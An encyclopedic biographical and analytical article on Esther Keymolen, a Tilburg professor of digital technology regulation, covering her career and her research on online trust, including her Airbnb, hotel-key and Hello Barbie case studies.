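# Esther Keymolen: career and work on trust in digital technology

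## What path led Keymolen from music and philosophy to a chair in Tilburg?

Esther Keymolen is a philosopher of technology who works in a law school. Since April 2022 she has been Professor of Digital Technology Regulation at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, and she also heads the chair's department, the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT). Her research is mostly about why people trust apps, platforms and connected devices that they have no way of checking, and what the companies and public bodies behind them would have to do to deserve that trust. Tilburg University's *Our experts on the topic Digital Society* adds "focus on ethics and philosophy of technology" to the chair's title, which helps explain why Keymolen holds it without a law degree.

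Philosophers of technology study what technology is and how it affects people's knowledge, choices and politics. Much of their work starts by doubting the common-sense view that tools are neutral and only the user's intentions matter.

Postphenomenology is a school within that field. Its practitioners take one technology at a time and describe how it changes what a person perceives and does. In a stock example, an ultrasound scan leads expectant parents to see the fetus as a possible patient and to face decisions that parents without the scan never had to make. Postphenomenologists call this mediation. The school's influence on Keymolen shows in her interest in the first-person view. In her biography for CPDP, the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference, she writes that she wants to know what trust and trustworthiness mean for the user of an AI application.

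Trust and trustworthiness are easy to confuse. In her doctoral thesis, *Trust on the Line*, Keymolen (2016) describes trust as acting as if one were sure how things will turn out while knowing that one cannot be. The person who trusts (the trustor) accepts being vulnerable to someone else (the trustee), who remains free to disappoint. Trustworthiness is the honesty, competence or care that makes it a good idea to rely on the trustee, whether a person or an organisation. Trust can exist without it, as when people trust swindlers, and a scrupulous company may still find that nobody believes its promises. A government that wants citizens to trust its algorithms can therefore try to persuade the citizens or improve the algorithms, which are very different projects.

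### Rotterdam and The Hague, 2004 to 2011

Keymolen's first degree was a bachelor's in vocal jazz and pop, which she received in August 2004 from Codarts, the arts university in Rotterdam, according to Tilburg University's career record. She still mentions it in professional biographies, usually in a separate sentence and without connecting it to her philosophy.

Keymolen then studied philosophy at Erasmus University Rotterdam, where she earned a bachelor's degree and, in February 2008, a master's. While still a student, she took her first academic job, as an assistant to Mireille Hildebrandt at the university's law school, from March to June 2006. From October 2006 to March 2008 she was an assistant to the philosopher Jos de Mul. A decade later, De Mul was one of her two doctoral supervisors and Hildebrandt sat on the committee that judged her thesis.

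In August 2008 Keymolen joined the staff of the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR, its Dutch initials), an advisory body in The Hague that studies long-term questions for the Dutch government. The council has a good deal of independence. WRR's *iOverheid* (2011) explains that the council draws up its own work programme, although by law it must consult the prime minister, who hears the other ministers.

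Keymolen worked on the *iOverheid* project and co-wrote the English book that came out of it, *iGovernment*, with Corien Prins (a law professor who was then a member of the council), Dennis Broeders, Henk Griffioen and Anne-Greet Keizer. The book examines how information technology affects the relation between a government and its citizens. The usual term at the time was "eGovernment", meaning government that uses digital tools. *iGovernment* argues that this term no longer described practice. Many separate decisions had produced a different kind of state, which runs on flows of information between linked systems and which the book calls iGovernment. Keymolen and her co-authors worry that officials still thought they were running the older kind, and that nobody had revised responsibilities to fit the new one.

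Prins and colleagues list a gradual loss of data quality among the complications of digitisation that citizens and officials will have to respond to. When an agency makes a mistake in a paper file, the mistake stays there and the agency can correct it. Once several agencies draw on the same data, the mistake spreads, and it's no longer obvious who should track it down.

At the council, Keymolen specialised in digital youth care. The Netherlands had built a National Reference Index, a system that lets professionals who are worried about the same child find one another. *Innocence Lost* (Keymolen and Broeders, 2013) traces the development of the index, which began as a political response to public outcry over the deaths of very young children in cases where the youth care system had failed. The paper also draws a parallel with Britain, where the case of Victoria Climbié set off a similar reform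 and digitisation of child and youth care.

Keymolen and Broeders found that the technology changed the work. The index was meant to support care, but in use it also brought elements of control into local youth care, along with functions and risks that no one had foreseen. They therefore reject the idea that digitising a social policy is neutral as to power and changes only the medium. Their finding concerns one Dutch system and doesn't show that every such index will change in the same way. But it is recognisably the postphenomenological point that tools change the practices they are used in, applied to a government database.

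There is some evidence that Keymolen's interest in trust dates back to her WRR years. In 2012 Keymolen, Prins and Charles Raab published the chapter "Trust and ICT: New Challenges for Public Administration". It is the oldest item in the short publication list accompanying *Mw. Esther Keymolen*, a biography from TIAS, a business school in Tilburg. Her thesis was already under way by then, so the chapter doesn't show whether her interest in trust or in digital government came first, but it does show that she combined the two from early on.

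### The doctorate and Leiden, 2011 to 2018

Keymolen left the council in April 2011 and returned to the philosophy faculty in Rotterdam as a doctoral researcher, funded by TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research. In the thesis acknowledgements, Keymolen thanks former WRR colleagues for always supporting the wish to do a doctorate. "Corien", evidently Prins, got the practical side going, and "Dennis" expertly cut half a chapter. An office-mate in Rotterdam came up with the thesis title.

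De Mul and Valerie Frissen supervised the thesis. Besides Hildebrandt, the other committee members were Simone van der Hof, a law professor from Leiden, and Peter-Paul Verbeek, one of the best-known postphenomenologists. This mixed group suited the thesis, which asks a philosophical question (why do people trust online services when they have clear reasons not to?) and answers it partly by looking at the rules and business models behind those services. Keymolen defended it on 21 April 2016.

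By then she had been working in Leiden for almost two years. In July 2014 she became a lecturer and academic coordinator at eLaw, the Center for Law and Digital Technologies at Leiden Law School. She was still finishing her thesis, and she credits her new colleagues with keeping up the pace of the writing. She and Van der Hof further developed the centre's advanced master's programme.

Keymolen became assistant professor of the philosophy of digital technologies in Leiden in March 2016, a month before her thesis defence, and in January 2017 she also became eLaw's director of education. TodaysArt's *Esther Keymolen* (2017), a biography for an arts festival, lists courses on the philosophy of technology, internet privacy and digital government. In the same years she wrote with Bibi van den Berg about control and trust in internet security.

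Keymolen moved from a philosophy faculty to a law faculty when she went to Leiden, and she has worked in law faculties since. Her Leiden job title still included the word "philosophy", so the move seems to have changed her audience more than her discipline. She was now teaching philosophy to people who would go on to draft contracts and advise regulators. Her profile is not unusual at eLaw. Francien Dechesne, who has a background in computer science, mathematics and philosophy, has worked at the centre for ten years, and since November 2025 has also held an endowed chair in Tilburg on data and AI for the rule of law. According to Leiden University's *Francien Dechesne appointed as Professor to endowed chair of AI and Law* (2025), that chair sits between TILT and Tilburg's department of cognitive science and AI.

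### Tilburg, from 2018

Keymolen moved to TILT in October 2018. The institute dates from 1994 and is one of the five departments of Tilburg Law School. In its annual report for 2021 and 2022, TILT (2023) counts about 80 researchers from more than 25 countries, among them lawyers, sociologists, economists and political scientists. They study how new technology upsets existing law, as when a self-driving car causes an accident but liability rules were written for cars with drivers, and how technology is itself used to regulate, as when an authority uses AI to make its decisions. TILT also runs a master's programme in law and technology that draws about 150 to 170 students a year.

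Keymolen started as an assistant professor; TIAS gives her title as Ethics, Law, and Policy of new Data Technologies. She became associate professor of the philosophy of data-driven technology in January 2021 and vice-dean of research that October, which gave her a seat on the law school's board. She took up the chair on 1 April 2022.

Keymolen's appointment dates from April 2022, although some accounts put it in 2024. Tilburg University's *Esther Keymolen appointed Professor of Digital Technology Regulation* (2022) is dated 1 April 2022, and TILT also lists the appointment under that month. Computable, a Dutch trade magazine for the IT sector, reported that the appointment took effect "per 1 april" without naming the year, but its article closely follows the university's announcement, including the dean's praise. The confusion may come partly from her 2024 inaugural address, which Tilburg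 University's *Publications TILT* lists as *Technological times: Looking out for the human*.

Under the brief that Tilburg University published for the chair, the new professor studies how liability, accountability and responsibility for AI work out in practice, and where they fit or clash with other values, particularly trust and trustworthiness. Harm from an AI system can be hard to foresee, because even specialists often can't see how the system arrives at its output. The result also depends on many parties, including the company that sells the system, its developers, its users and the makers of other technologies it relies on. This makes it hard to determine who is responsible when something goes wrong and whom people should have trusted. The research pays special attention to self-regulation from below, such as design principles, impact assessments and codes of conduct, and is meant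 to be useful to legislators, courts and practising lawyers.

Keymolen still holds the chair, but she is no longer vice-dean for research, although her Tilburg University profile lists that post as current. By May 2024 Elies van Sliedregt held it, according to Tilburg University's *About Tilburg Law School*, and a February 2026 Tilburg vacancy on AcademicTransfer names Inge Graef as vice-dean. The profile is probably out of date.

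Keymolen's newer post is head of TILT. Ronald Leenes led the institute until February 2022, and Saskia Lavrijssen succeeded him and was still head at the end of that year. Amsterdam Trust Summit's *Esther Keymolen* (2025), a biography for a meeting that August, names Keymolen as head, and she writes the same in the first person in her CPDP biography, which was still online in August 2026. Keymolen must have become head between the start of 2023 and the summer of 2025.

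### Teaching and research projects

Much of Keymolen's teaching is for people who will build data systems. Her course "Law, Ethics and Entrepreneurship" is part of the master's in Data Science and Entrepreneurship at the Jheronimus Academy of Data Science in Den Bosch. The TILT staff who teach there want law and ethics to be an integral part of the training because they expect data scientists to run into legal and moral problems, whether or not they have been prepared for them.

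Geert Vervaeke, then dean of the law school, described Keymolen in 2022 as a teacher with a mission to strengthen "techno-moral knowledge, attitudes and skills" in data scientists and other AI professionals. The phrase resembles a term Keymolen uses in her work, "techno-moral competences", which refers to the traits and skills that help technologists notice and deal with the ethical side of what they make.

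Since 2018 she has done most of her research in teams. She and the legal scholar Jurgen Goossens lead a project on blockchains, which are digital records that many computers keep jointly, with no single owner. With Charlotte van Oirsouw and Ana Stanojević, they study what role public bodies should play in these networks and whether designers can build in transparency, trust and legitimacy from the start. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) funded the project for four years. In 2021 TILT also reported that the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had recognized Keymolen and Gert Meyers for what TILT calls the Chain project.

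ALGOSOC, short for Public Values in the Algorithmic Society, is a much larger programme, running from October 2022 to October 2032 on a grant of more than €30 million. Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam leads the consortium. Prins led Tilburg's part in the bid and Keymolen is a co-investigator, so the two are again studying how automated systems affect public institutions, as they did at the WRR. They have also kept up their advisory work. According to Tilburg University, both contributed to a conference in March 2026 on the skills that scientists need for policy work.

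Keymolen is one of more than twenty researchers on a third long project, which runs from August 2019 to the end of 2029. Its dates and membership fit Digital Legal Studies, a collaboration of four Dutch law schools that TILT coordinates.

This teamwork led to a practical handbook on non-discrimination by design, commissioned by the Dutch Ministry of the Interior. Keymolen wrote it with Bart van der Sloot and Merel Noorman of TILT and with researchers from Eindhoven University of Technology, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. It explains the technical, legal and organisational steps that companies and public bodies need to take to keep their algorithms from discriminating. Covering all three kinds of steps is a strength, since a fair algorithm can still do harm in a careless organisation, but the handbook's effect depends on organisations choosing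 to follow it.

### Advisory work

Since 2022 Keymolen has also advised a string of public bodies directly. The table follows the dates that Tilburg University gives.

| Body | Subject of the advice | Period |
|---|---|---|
| National Police, ethics sounding board | Ethical issues in police use of technology | Since January 2022 |
| City of Eindhoven and Brainport Smart District | Ethics of data-driven projects in the city and in a "smart" district | Since April 2022 |
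| IPO, the association of the Dutch provinces | Ethics of digitisation in provincial policy | January 2023 to July 2024 |
| Ministry of Finance, advisory committee on analytics | Risk models and algorithms in the tax, customs and benefits services | March 2023 to March 2026 |
| Council for the Judiciary, AI think tank | AI developments within the courts | Since May 2025 |

The work for the provinces and the Ministry of Finance has ended. The ministry appointment lasted three years, from 17 March to 17 March, which looks like a fixed term that expired rather than a resignation. The roles for the police, Eindhoven and the judiciary have no end date. Most of these bodies hold powers that citizens can't avoid by going elsewhere. Taxpayers can't choose another tax office, for example, whereas someone who distrusts a home-rental platform can book a hotel.

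## How does the doctoral thesis explain trust online?

*Trust on the Line* opens with an ordinary day in which someone reads about the Snowden revelations on a phone in bed, isn't surprised, and checks the weather. Later they look for the green browser icon that marks a secure connection, then wire money to a friend. Keymolen is puzzled that people know about mass surveillance, cyberattacks and advertisements built on their personal data, yet don't seem to act any differently.

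She concludes that the paradox is part of all trust, not only trust online, because someone who knew how things would turn out would not need to trust. The internet changes whom and what people have to trust, and how much of it they can see.

### The leap

Keymolen starts from the work of Guido Möllering, a professor of organisation and management who sorted research on trust into three groups. The first treats trust as a rational choice, the second as a routine that people follow without much thought, and the third as something that grows as people deal with one another. Möllering accepts all of these as grounds for trust but thinks they leave out the act of trusting itself. Even good grounds are never quite enough for someone to act on, so the trustor must also make what Möllering calls a leap of faith. The uncertainty remains, but the trustor stops treating it as a problem. People may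 not even notice that they have made this leap. In Keymolen's example, someone lends a friend a scarf and realises that trust was involved only when the friend leaves it on a train.

Keymolen draws half of her explanation for the gap from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who published a short book on trust in 1968. Luhmann begins with complexity, the idea that the world always holds more possibilities than anyone can deal with. The future could go many ways, and other people are free to do things nobody expected. A person who tried to allow for every possibility would be unable to act. Trust reduces this complexity by letting all but one of the possible futures fade into the background. Luhmann says that trust rests on an illusion because the dangers haven't changed.

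Luhmann also distinguishes trust from familiarity and confidence. Familiarity is the background that people never question, such as the assumption that others see roughly the same world as they do. Confidence is an expectation people hold without considering any alternative, such as that a bridge will hold. Trust involves a risk that the trustor could have declined. If the bridge collapses, people blame the government, but a parent whose babysitter turns out badly will think "I should never have trusted her". Trust depends on familiarity, because nobody can take a chance on a stranger while also wondering whether the ordinary rules of life still apply.

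Luhmann doesn't explain why humans in particular experience this complexity, so Keymolen turns to Helmuth Plessner, a founder of philosophical anthropology, the philosophical study of what a human being is. According to Plessner, animals live in the here and now, in surroundings that fit what they can do. Humans live that way too, but they can also step back and look at their own lives. They then see that things could have been otherwise and that they have no direct access to anyone else's mind. They also find that they have no ready-made place in the world and have to build one out of language, customs, houses and tools, which is why Plessner calls humans "artificial by nature".

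Two further principles of Plessner's do a lot of work later in the thesis. "Mediated immediacy" means that people reach the world through tools and language and yet experience it as direct. The "utopian standpoint" is the longing for a firm ground that would end the uncertainty for good. (Keymolen returned to Plessner in her 2024 inaugural address.)

The combination is a little forced, as Keymolen admits. Luhmann came to dislike philosophical anthropology, and she doubts that he would have welcomed being paired with Plessner. A reader who rejects Plessner's line between humans and animals can still accept Luhmann's part of the argument, since an open future and the unpredictability of other people are enough to explain why people need trust. Plessner adds a link to technology. The same gap that makes people trust also makes them build things, and the things they build acquire what Plessner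 calls a weight of their own, with effects that nobody planned. If that's right, trust can't pass through a phone or a website unchanged.

### From people to systems

A society with air travel and central banks cannot rely only on trust between people who know each other. Drawing on Luhmann and the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, Keymolen argues that in late modernity people increasingly rely on system trust. They drink tap water without knowing who tested it and take pills without having read the research. They trust that experts know what they are doing and that the system has checks to catch the experts' mistakes.

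Personal trust still matters, though. The thesis describes a nervous airline passenger who knows that flying is statistically safe and that the company has a good record, but still watches the cabin crew's faces. When the crew draw the curtain, the anxiety returns. The attendants probably couldn't prevent a crash, but their calm helps make the passenger willing to fasten the seat belt. Giddens calls the places where the public meets a system's staff "access points".

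The internet is also a large system that few users understand, so Keymolen asks whether it can serve as a familiar world, stable and shared enough for trust to begin. It did in its early days, when the builders of ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, worked together informally. They kept the network open to almost any device and left security to its users, who were then mostly the builders themselves.

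HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, calls the idea that the internet is built on trust one of its "most noble narratives". It gives a similar account of the early history, in which the network worked despite its uncertainties because operators knew and trusted each other. But HIIG also points out that engineers still can't generally be certain that the routing announcements they receive from other networks are valid. Keymolen's later chapters are mostly about users' trust, but the people who keep the network running evidently need trust too.

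From the 1990s on, companies and governments became more involved in the internet. In Keymolen's account, they maintain the standards and services that make it predictable, but they also use it for their own ends, as when the US National Security Agency put secret back doors into its infrastructure or the Turkish government blocked Twitter before the elections of March 2014. So the internet is familiar enough for people to act on trust, but the companies and governments that keep it familiar can also disrupt it. More control wouldn't simply solve this, because complete security would leave people with nothing to entrust to anyone. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, on whom Keymolen draws here, warns that it would also mean giving up freedom.

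### The four Cs

To study a particular device or service, Keymolen looks at it on four levels, which she calls the four Cs:

- Context is what the user experiences, such as the app on the screen or a chat with a host.
- Construction is how the thing is built, including the algorithms that collect data and decide what the user gets to see.
- Curation covers the parties that run and steer it, usually a company, and what they want from it.
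- Codification is the rules, from legislation to terms and conditions and technical protocols.

In the abstract of the published book, Keymolen uses "code" instead of the thesis's "construction", and she describes curation as business interests and codification as the legal side. The thesis doesn't present the list as a complete description of the internet. It leaves out the physical cables, for instance, because they matter less to how users come to trust.

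All four are necessary because the companies behind a smartphone, unlike the maker of a bicycle, stay connected to it after the sale. A bicycle has long had a settled form, but these companies can change how a phone works overnight, and they receive data from it, so in Keymolen's terms it never leaves the beta stage. Users notice little of this because a well-designed device recedes from attention while it is in use. When people do stop to judge it, they tend to ask only whether it works.

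Someone who studied context alone would therefore find plenty of trust but miss much of what it exposes people to. Studying only the privacy policy wouldn't explain why people felt at ease. Keymolen also wants to use the framework to judge whether people's trust is justified and at which level someone could intervene.

### What happens on Airbnb

The thesis has two test cases, the hotel room key and Airbnb. In July 2015, Airbnb reported more than 35 million registered users and 1.2 million places to stay. Keymolen picks it because of a claim by Rachel Botsman and Roo Rogers, whose 2010 book *What's Mine Is Yours* was a founding text of the sharing economy. They held that "technology is reinventing old forms of trust". In their view, online platforms remove middlemen such as hotels, and people rely on reputation instead, as they once did in villages where everyone heard about bad behaviour.

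At the level of context, they seem to be right. Guest and host see each other's profiles, read reviews and exchange messages before a booking. But the reviews are a poor substitute for village gossip. In one analysis of 600,000 listings that Keymolen cites, nearly 95 per cent had ratings between 4.5 and 5 stars, so a guest learns very little from them. Ert and colleagues found that review scores had no effect on prices, apparently because almost all the scores were high. The host's photograph did affect guests' choices, although only 8 per cent of guests mentioned it. Photographs were a tool for building trust, but they also made room for discrimination. Edelman and Luca found that non-black hosts charged about 12 per cent more than black hosts for an equivalent rental.

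Construction plays a part because a search algorithm ranks the listings by their quality, how easy they are to book and what the guest seems to like. In April 2015 Airbnb began to take account of hosts' preferences too, and matches rose by 3.75 per cent. Keymolen argues that without this sorting, a worldwide list of strangers would be too complex for trust to work. Software partly creates the feeling of being among like-minded people, and Airbnb keeps the core of that software secret.

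Airbnb does much more than introduce people to each other. After guests ransacked a host's home in 2011, the host blogged about it and accused Airbnb of offering no support. Airbnb then invested in a Trust and Safety team, whose recruits included former intelligence officers. The company gives users trust scores and investigates those who score too low. If a host mentions Western Union to a guest, Airbnb blocks the message, because the two may be planning to pay outside the platform. Before the 2013 Super Bowl, staff phoned every group of eight or more that had booked in New Orleans and reminded them to take care of the homes.

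Some of this protects users and some protects revenue, and these aims can conflict. Airbnb stops hosts and guests from swapping phone numbers before a booking. That hinders scammers and secures the company's fee, but it also keeps honest people from checking up on each other.

Finally, outside rules affect the relationship between host and guest, who can trust each other completely and still be doing something illegal. Airbnb disclaimed liability and told hosts to check local law themselves. In New York State at the time, residents could let their homes for less than 30 days only if they were present during the stay. New York's Environmental Control Board fined the host Nigel Warren $2,400 in 2013, and he won his appeal only because his roommate had been at home.

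Keymolen concludes that this is a new kind of trust, which she calls interpersonal system trust. Users feel that they are dealing with a person, but a system they barely notice has ranked and scored that person and monitored the conversation. This differs from an airline passenger's trust, because the passenger can at least see the airline's staff. Airbnb keeps its own staff in the background and lets users be the human face of the system.

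Airbnb seems to differ from earlier mediators because it works continuously and mostly out of sight while its users believe they are on their own. This is a narrower claim than "a new form of trust", but the evidence supports it. The mere presence of a mediator can't set Airbnb apart, because hotels and banks have long stood between strangers, and Keymolen's own premise is that technology or culture mediates every interaction. In practice, a host who has a terrible guest may lose trust in the whole platform, rather than just the guest, unless Airbnb can persuade the host that it was bad luck.

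### A world that is too familiar

Airbnb and many other services tailor their search results to each user. In her chapter on personalisation, Keymolen argues that although trust needs a familiar world, such tailoring can make an environment too familiar.

The argument depends on people having a shared world. Other people are a main source of uncertainty in life, and we manage it by assuming that they live in roughly the same world and hold roughly the same norms. A personalised service shows each user a world that fits that user's existing tastes and beliefs. That world will feel like home, but people who mostly meet confirmation of their own views get less practice at taking the perspective of someone who thinks differently, which widens the gap that trust has to cross. In the passage on Plessner's animals, which live in surroundings that suit them perfectly and can't see beyond them, Keymolen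 refers directly to the chapter on personalisation.

A second problem is that the company behind a service can see its users in detail, but they can't see that it is looking. Keymolen calls this "invisible visibility". A thermometer shows everyone the same temperature, whereas "online the temperature fluctuates depending on who is looking", so a customer would struggle to find out that a price is higher because she uses a Mac. Profiling that works well gives people no hint that they are being tracked. A badly aimed advertisement may alert them, but it may also reassure them, because such a clumsy system hardly seems dangerous.

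The argument about invisible visibility is the stronger of the two. It depends only on the fact that companies collect and use data in ways their users can't follow. The argument about a lost common world also depends on the empirical claim that personalisation cuts people off from other views enough to weaken trust. Keymolen mostly presents this as a question or as something that "may" happen.

Keymolen's claims about awareness are also in tension. She writes that people must know something is at stake in order to trust. Yet confidence was supposed to mean not thinking about alternatives, and the lender of the scarf discovered the trust only afterwards. If awareness is strictly necessary, much of the behaviour she set out to explain isn't trust. On the most charitable reading, a rough idea of the situation is enough. People can be said to trust because they know in general that companies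 collect data, although they don't know what this particular app does with theirs. Keymolen accordingly says that their confidence covers how well the device works, but not necessarily what else the company does.

Companies collect the data partly because they hope to predict what people will do. Keymolen sees in this the utopian longing Plessner described, with technology taking over the role religion used to have. If prediction were perfect, trust would be pointless. Data scientists themselves say it won't be, but people easily mistake a probability for a fact when it comes from a computer. The title of her essay "A utopian belief in big data" refers to the same longing.

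### Is trust just a good estimate?

The main rival to this account comes from rational-choice theory. The sociologist James Coleman treated trust as a bet. Let *p* be the chance that the trustee proves reliable, *G* the trustor's gain if so and *L* the trustor's loss if not. The bet is worth taking if *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*. If a good stay saves a guest €100 compared with a hotel and a bad one costs €900, the guest should book only if the chance of a good stay is above 90 per cent. The political theorist Russell Hardin added that trustees are usually reliable when they have an interest in keeping the relationship going.

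This view is better than Keymolen's brief treatment of it suggests. It easily resolves her opening paradox, since people can know of real dangers and still reasonably decide that the risk on any given day is small and the convenience large. It also explains much of what Airbnb does. Reviews give hosts something to lose, identity checks raise *p*, and insurance lowers *L*. Nobody has to calculate consciously, because a habit can reflect an estimate. The theory also provides a way to tell when trust is a mistake, which the idea of a leap of faith does not, because the leap looks the same whether the trustee is honest or a crook.

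Keymolen, following Möllering, replies that people can't use an estimate to decide when they have enough certainty to act. A rational-choice theorist would say that they should stop looking when more information isn't worth the effort of getting it, but judging that takes another estimate, and they have to stop estimating at some point. Her own cases support a stronger objection, which is that users can't put a number on the reliability of a data broker they have never heard of, or on a loss they will never be able to trace. Coleman's formula is still correct in such cases, but users have no values to put into it. Defenders of the formula can accept this and call it a problem of bad information. The two sides would then agree about what is wrong with the platforms and differ mainly about what to call trust.

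Case studies like these can't settle that difference, but they can show that a theory has overlooked something. A single blocked message is enough to prove that Airbnb is not a neutral noticeboard, and so the comparison with a village fails. But the Airbnb chapter relies on company pages, press reports and other people's studies, so it can't show how often the company intervenes or what its users believe about it. Continued use doesn't prove trust either. Keymolen herself notes that people may lose a great deal by giving up Google or Facebook, and some users may just be resigned to them.

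A better test would be to tell people what goes on behind the screen and see how they respond. Keymolen expects that finding out can be devastating for trust. The Snowden revelations resembled such a test on a huge scale. She observes in a footnote that they hurt the American technology industry, while ordinary users, judging by their behaviour, seemed less disturbed. Those users could have been making a leap of faith, judging the risk sensibly or showing indifference.

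## What did the framework show about hotel keys, smart dolls and internet security?

### A key that guests forget to return

The other test case in Keymolen's thesis, the hotel room key, starts from a story by the French sociologist Bruno Latour. Guests keep forgetting to hand in their keys. The manager asks them politely and puts up a sign, but neither helps much. Then an inventor suggests attaching a heavy metal weight to each key, and most guests bring theirs back, just to get rid of the lump in their pocket. For Latour, this showed that sociologists must study objects as well as people to explain why people behave as they do.

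In *Trust in the networked era*, Keymolen (2018) retells Latour's story of the hotel key as one about trust and extends it to newer keys. She asks how the relation between hotel owner and guest changes each time the key does. Latour's story is a thought experiment, but for the newer keys she uses hotels' press releases and privacy policies, a lock maker's brochures, trade news and a few small surveys.

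With a metal key, the hotel owner does much of the trusting. The hotel has the guest's name, address and card details from check-in, but it can't tell where the key is once the guest goes out. The weight attached to the key makes its return more likely. Keymolen describes the owner's trust as now spread over the guest, the key and the weight, though a guest can still leave with both the key and the weight. Guests trust the staff not to come in unannounced, and trust that no stranger has a key to the room. That was a real risk, because hotels often replaced a lost key with a copy instead of changing the lock, and the key ring usually showed the hotel's name and the room number. In the 1960s and 1970s, such keys sold on the black market for $500.

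The keycard succeeded partly because of a crime. In 1974 an intruder raped the singer Connie Francis in her hotel room, after getting in through a sliding door that looked locked but opened easily. A court found that the hotel had not taken reasonable care, and Francis and her husband received $1.5 million in damages. In the thesis, Keymolen describes how Tor Sornes, a Norwegian inventor and an admirer of Francis, responded with a plastic card whose 32 holes allowed more than four billion combinations. A card for the corridor door wouldn't have stopped that intruder, but hotels and their insurers learned from the lawsuit that they could be liable for poor security and became more willing to pay for good locks.

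A new card costs very little, so the owner no longer has to care whether guests return the old one. The card lowered what the owner stood to lose, whereas Latour's weight changed what guests did. Guests are safer too, because the hotel can cancel a lost card and the room number usually isn't on it. In the article, Keymolen therefore concludes that the card made both sides less vulnerable. But in her thesis she notes that hotels can connect their locks to a central computer, and that the lock maker Assa Abloy sells software that cancels a card when someone tries it on several doors and shows where a user was last registered. So hotels could already follow guests to some extent by card, and the step from card to phone is smaller than the article suggests.

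In July 2014 Hilton announced that guests would be able to open their room doors with a phone. They would choose a room from a floor plan in the hotel's app, receive an encrypted code on the day of arrival and skip the front desk. In an earlier trial, in 2010, the Clarion Hotel in Stockholm lent 30 guests suitable phones, and almost all said they would use such a key again.

The app also lets the hotel follow guests around the building. It recognises signals from small Bluetooth transmitters called beacons, so the hotel can, for example, send guests an offer when they are near the pool. Hilton stated in its privacy policy at the time that it might collect personal information at every contact with a guest, including income, passport number and travel history, and add information from airlines, credit card companies and social media. It classed data about the use of the digital key as "other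 information", which it could disclose "for any purpose". Starwood, another chain, could obtain a guest's list of Facebook friends through its app, so people who had never stayed there might end up in its database.

Keymolen argues that this potentially reverses the roles. The guest now has to trust the hotel and its suppliers to handle the data properly and keep the system secure, but can't check whether they do, because the companies don't share the technical details. Marriott even disclaimed liability for guests' losses through the digital key, including losses from negligence. Keymolen remarks in the thesis that hotels seem to be handing back to guests part of the responsibility that the court had placed on hotels in the Francis case.

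Most guests probably ask only whether the phone will open the door. If trust requires awareness of a risk, as Keymolen holds, using the phone as a key doesn't count as trusting the hotel with their data. She wants designers to build interfaces that show users whom they are dealing with and where their information goes.

The reversal is a little overstated. Guests depended on hotels for their safety long before phones served as keys, as the Francis case shows, and Keymolen herself calls the digital key "the icing on the cake" of data collection that hotels had been doing for years. Her sources also show only what hotels said in 2015 that they might do with the data, not what they did or what guests believed.

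### Hello Barbie

In *Can I still trust you, my dear doll?*, Keymolen and Van der Hof (2019) ask what happens to trust between children, parents and toy companies when a toy goes online. Their main example is Hello Barbie, a doll that Mattel released in 2015. When a child held down the belt buckle and spoke, the doll sent the audio to the servers of ToyTalk, later renamed PullString, as Infosecurity Magazine explains. ToyTalk's software worked out what the child had said and supplied Barbie's answer.

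Keymolen and Van der Hof go through the four Cs in turn. They didn't study any families themselves, so their evidence about parents and children comes mostly from interviews that McReynolds and colleagues published in 2017. The rest of their material comes from Mattel's answers to customers' questions, customer reviews, security and consumer reports, and the law.

At the level of context, the doll gives the child something to talk to, but it also lets the parents monitor the child, since they can play back or delete the conversations through an online account. Children generally don't know this. When one parent explained it, the child answered, "That's pretty scary." The doll can therefore damage trust within a family even if the companies behave perfectly.

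The parents in the interviews weren't very worried about what the doll might say, because it could say so little. It often went round in loops and could discuss only certain subjects. Keymolen and Van der Hof think this made it easier to trust, but only for the time being. The companies could use the recordings to improve the speech recognition, so the doll might later do things that the parents hadn't expected when they bought it. (Hence their suggestion of a warning signal before a doll becomes smarter.)

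The construction of smart toys brings in risks that a family can't see. Independent hackers had found ways to listen in through the toys, make them misbehave or track a child's location. Hello Barbie used Wi-Fi, so in theory an attacker could be anywhere, whereas someone attacking the doll Cayla, which used Bluetooth, had to be nearby. A doll that suddenly behaves strangely will at least alert the parents, but if an attacker quietly copies recordings, nothing seems wrong and the parents have no reason to reconsider. Parents who want to know more have to search the terms and the company's website, which won't tell them everything because the companies keep their systems secret. The article's first finding is that children and parents are unaware of important vulnerabilities.

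The makers' values are also hard to see. The Norwegian Consumer Council found that Hello Barbie talked much more about clothes and toys, while i-Que, a robot aimed at boys, steered the conversation towards science and lasers. The makers of Cayla and i-Que had blocked words such as "homosexual" and "atheism" in the toys' Norwegian apps.

Keymolen and Van der Hof's statement that nobody had yet reported a malicious attack involving smart toys was already out of date. In *Speaking Ill of the Discontinued* (2018), the internet ethicist Irina Raicu described a 2017 data breach at CloudPets, a brand of connected soft toys. The company had left exposed a database with more than two million voice recordings by children and parents. Thieves stole the database and held it for ransom more than once, though they did not attack the toys themselves.

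The curators of Hello Barbie included Mattel, ToyTalk and other service providers that Mattel didn't clearly identify. The police could also become involved if someone reviewing a conversation feared for a child's safety. Keymolen and Van der Hof's second finding is that this network creates what they call hybrid ownership. The family buys the doll, but the companies can still change how it works or where its data goes, and they decide what the family can adjust. The term describes this uneven control after the sale, not shared legal ownership.

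The third finding, at the level of codification, is that the law protects children badly and may worsen the problem. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, relies on parents to consent to the use of their children's data. Keymolen and Van der Hof call this parental control essentially an illusion. Parents rarely read privacy policies, would learn little from the vague wording if they did, and can only accept the terms or do without some or all of the toy's functions. Children also want some privacy from their parents. A child who knows that a parent may be listening could play less freely, and one who expects a refusal might avoid asking for permission. Keymolen and Van der Hof put more hope in toys that collect little data and in assessments of how laws and products affect children's rights.

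The criticism of parental consent is convincing, but the claim that the law worsens trust within families is less so. The GDPR requires consent in some cases, but it doesn't require companies to let parents listen to their children's games. The makers of Hello Barbie chose to offer that feature. The interviews also can't show how often consent rules lead children to deceive their parents.

### What happened to the doll

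Keymolen and Van der Hof write about Hello Barbie in the present tense, but the doll had been off the market since 2017, and ToyTalk had stopped updating the app. Raicu warned that discontinued toys remain in children's bedrooms with their weaknesses unfixed. This is perhaps the best illustration of hybrid ownership, since the family still has the doll but relies on a company that no longer maintains it to keep it safe.

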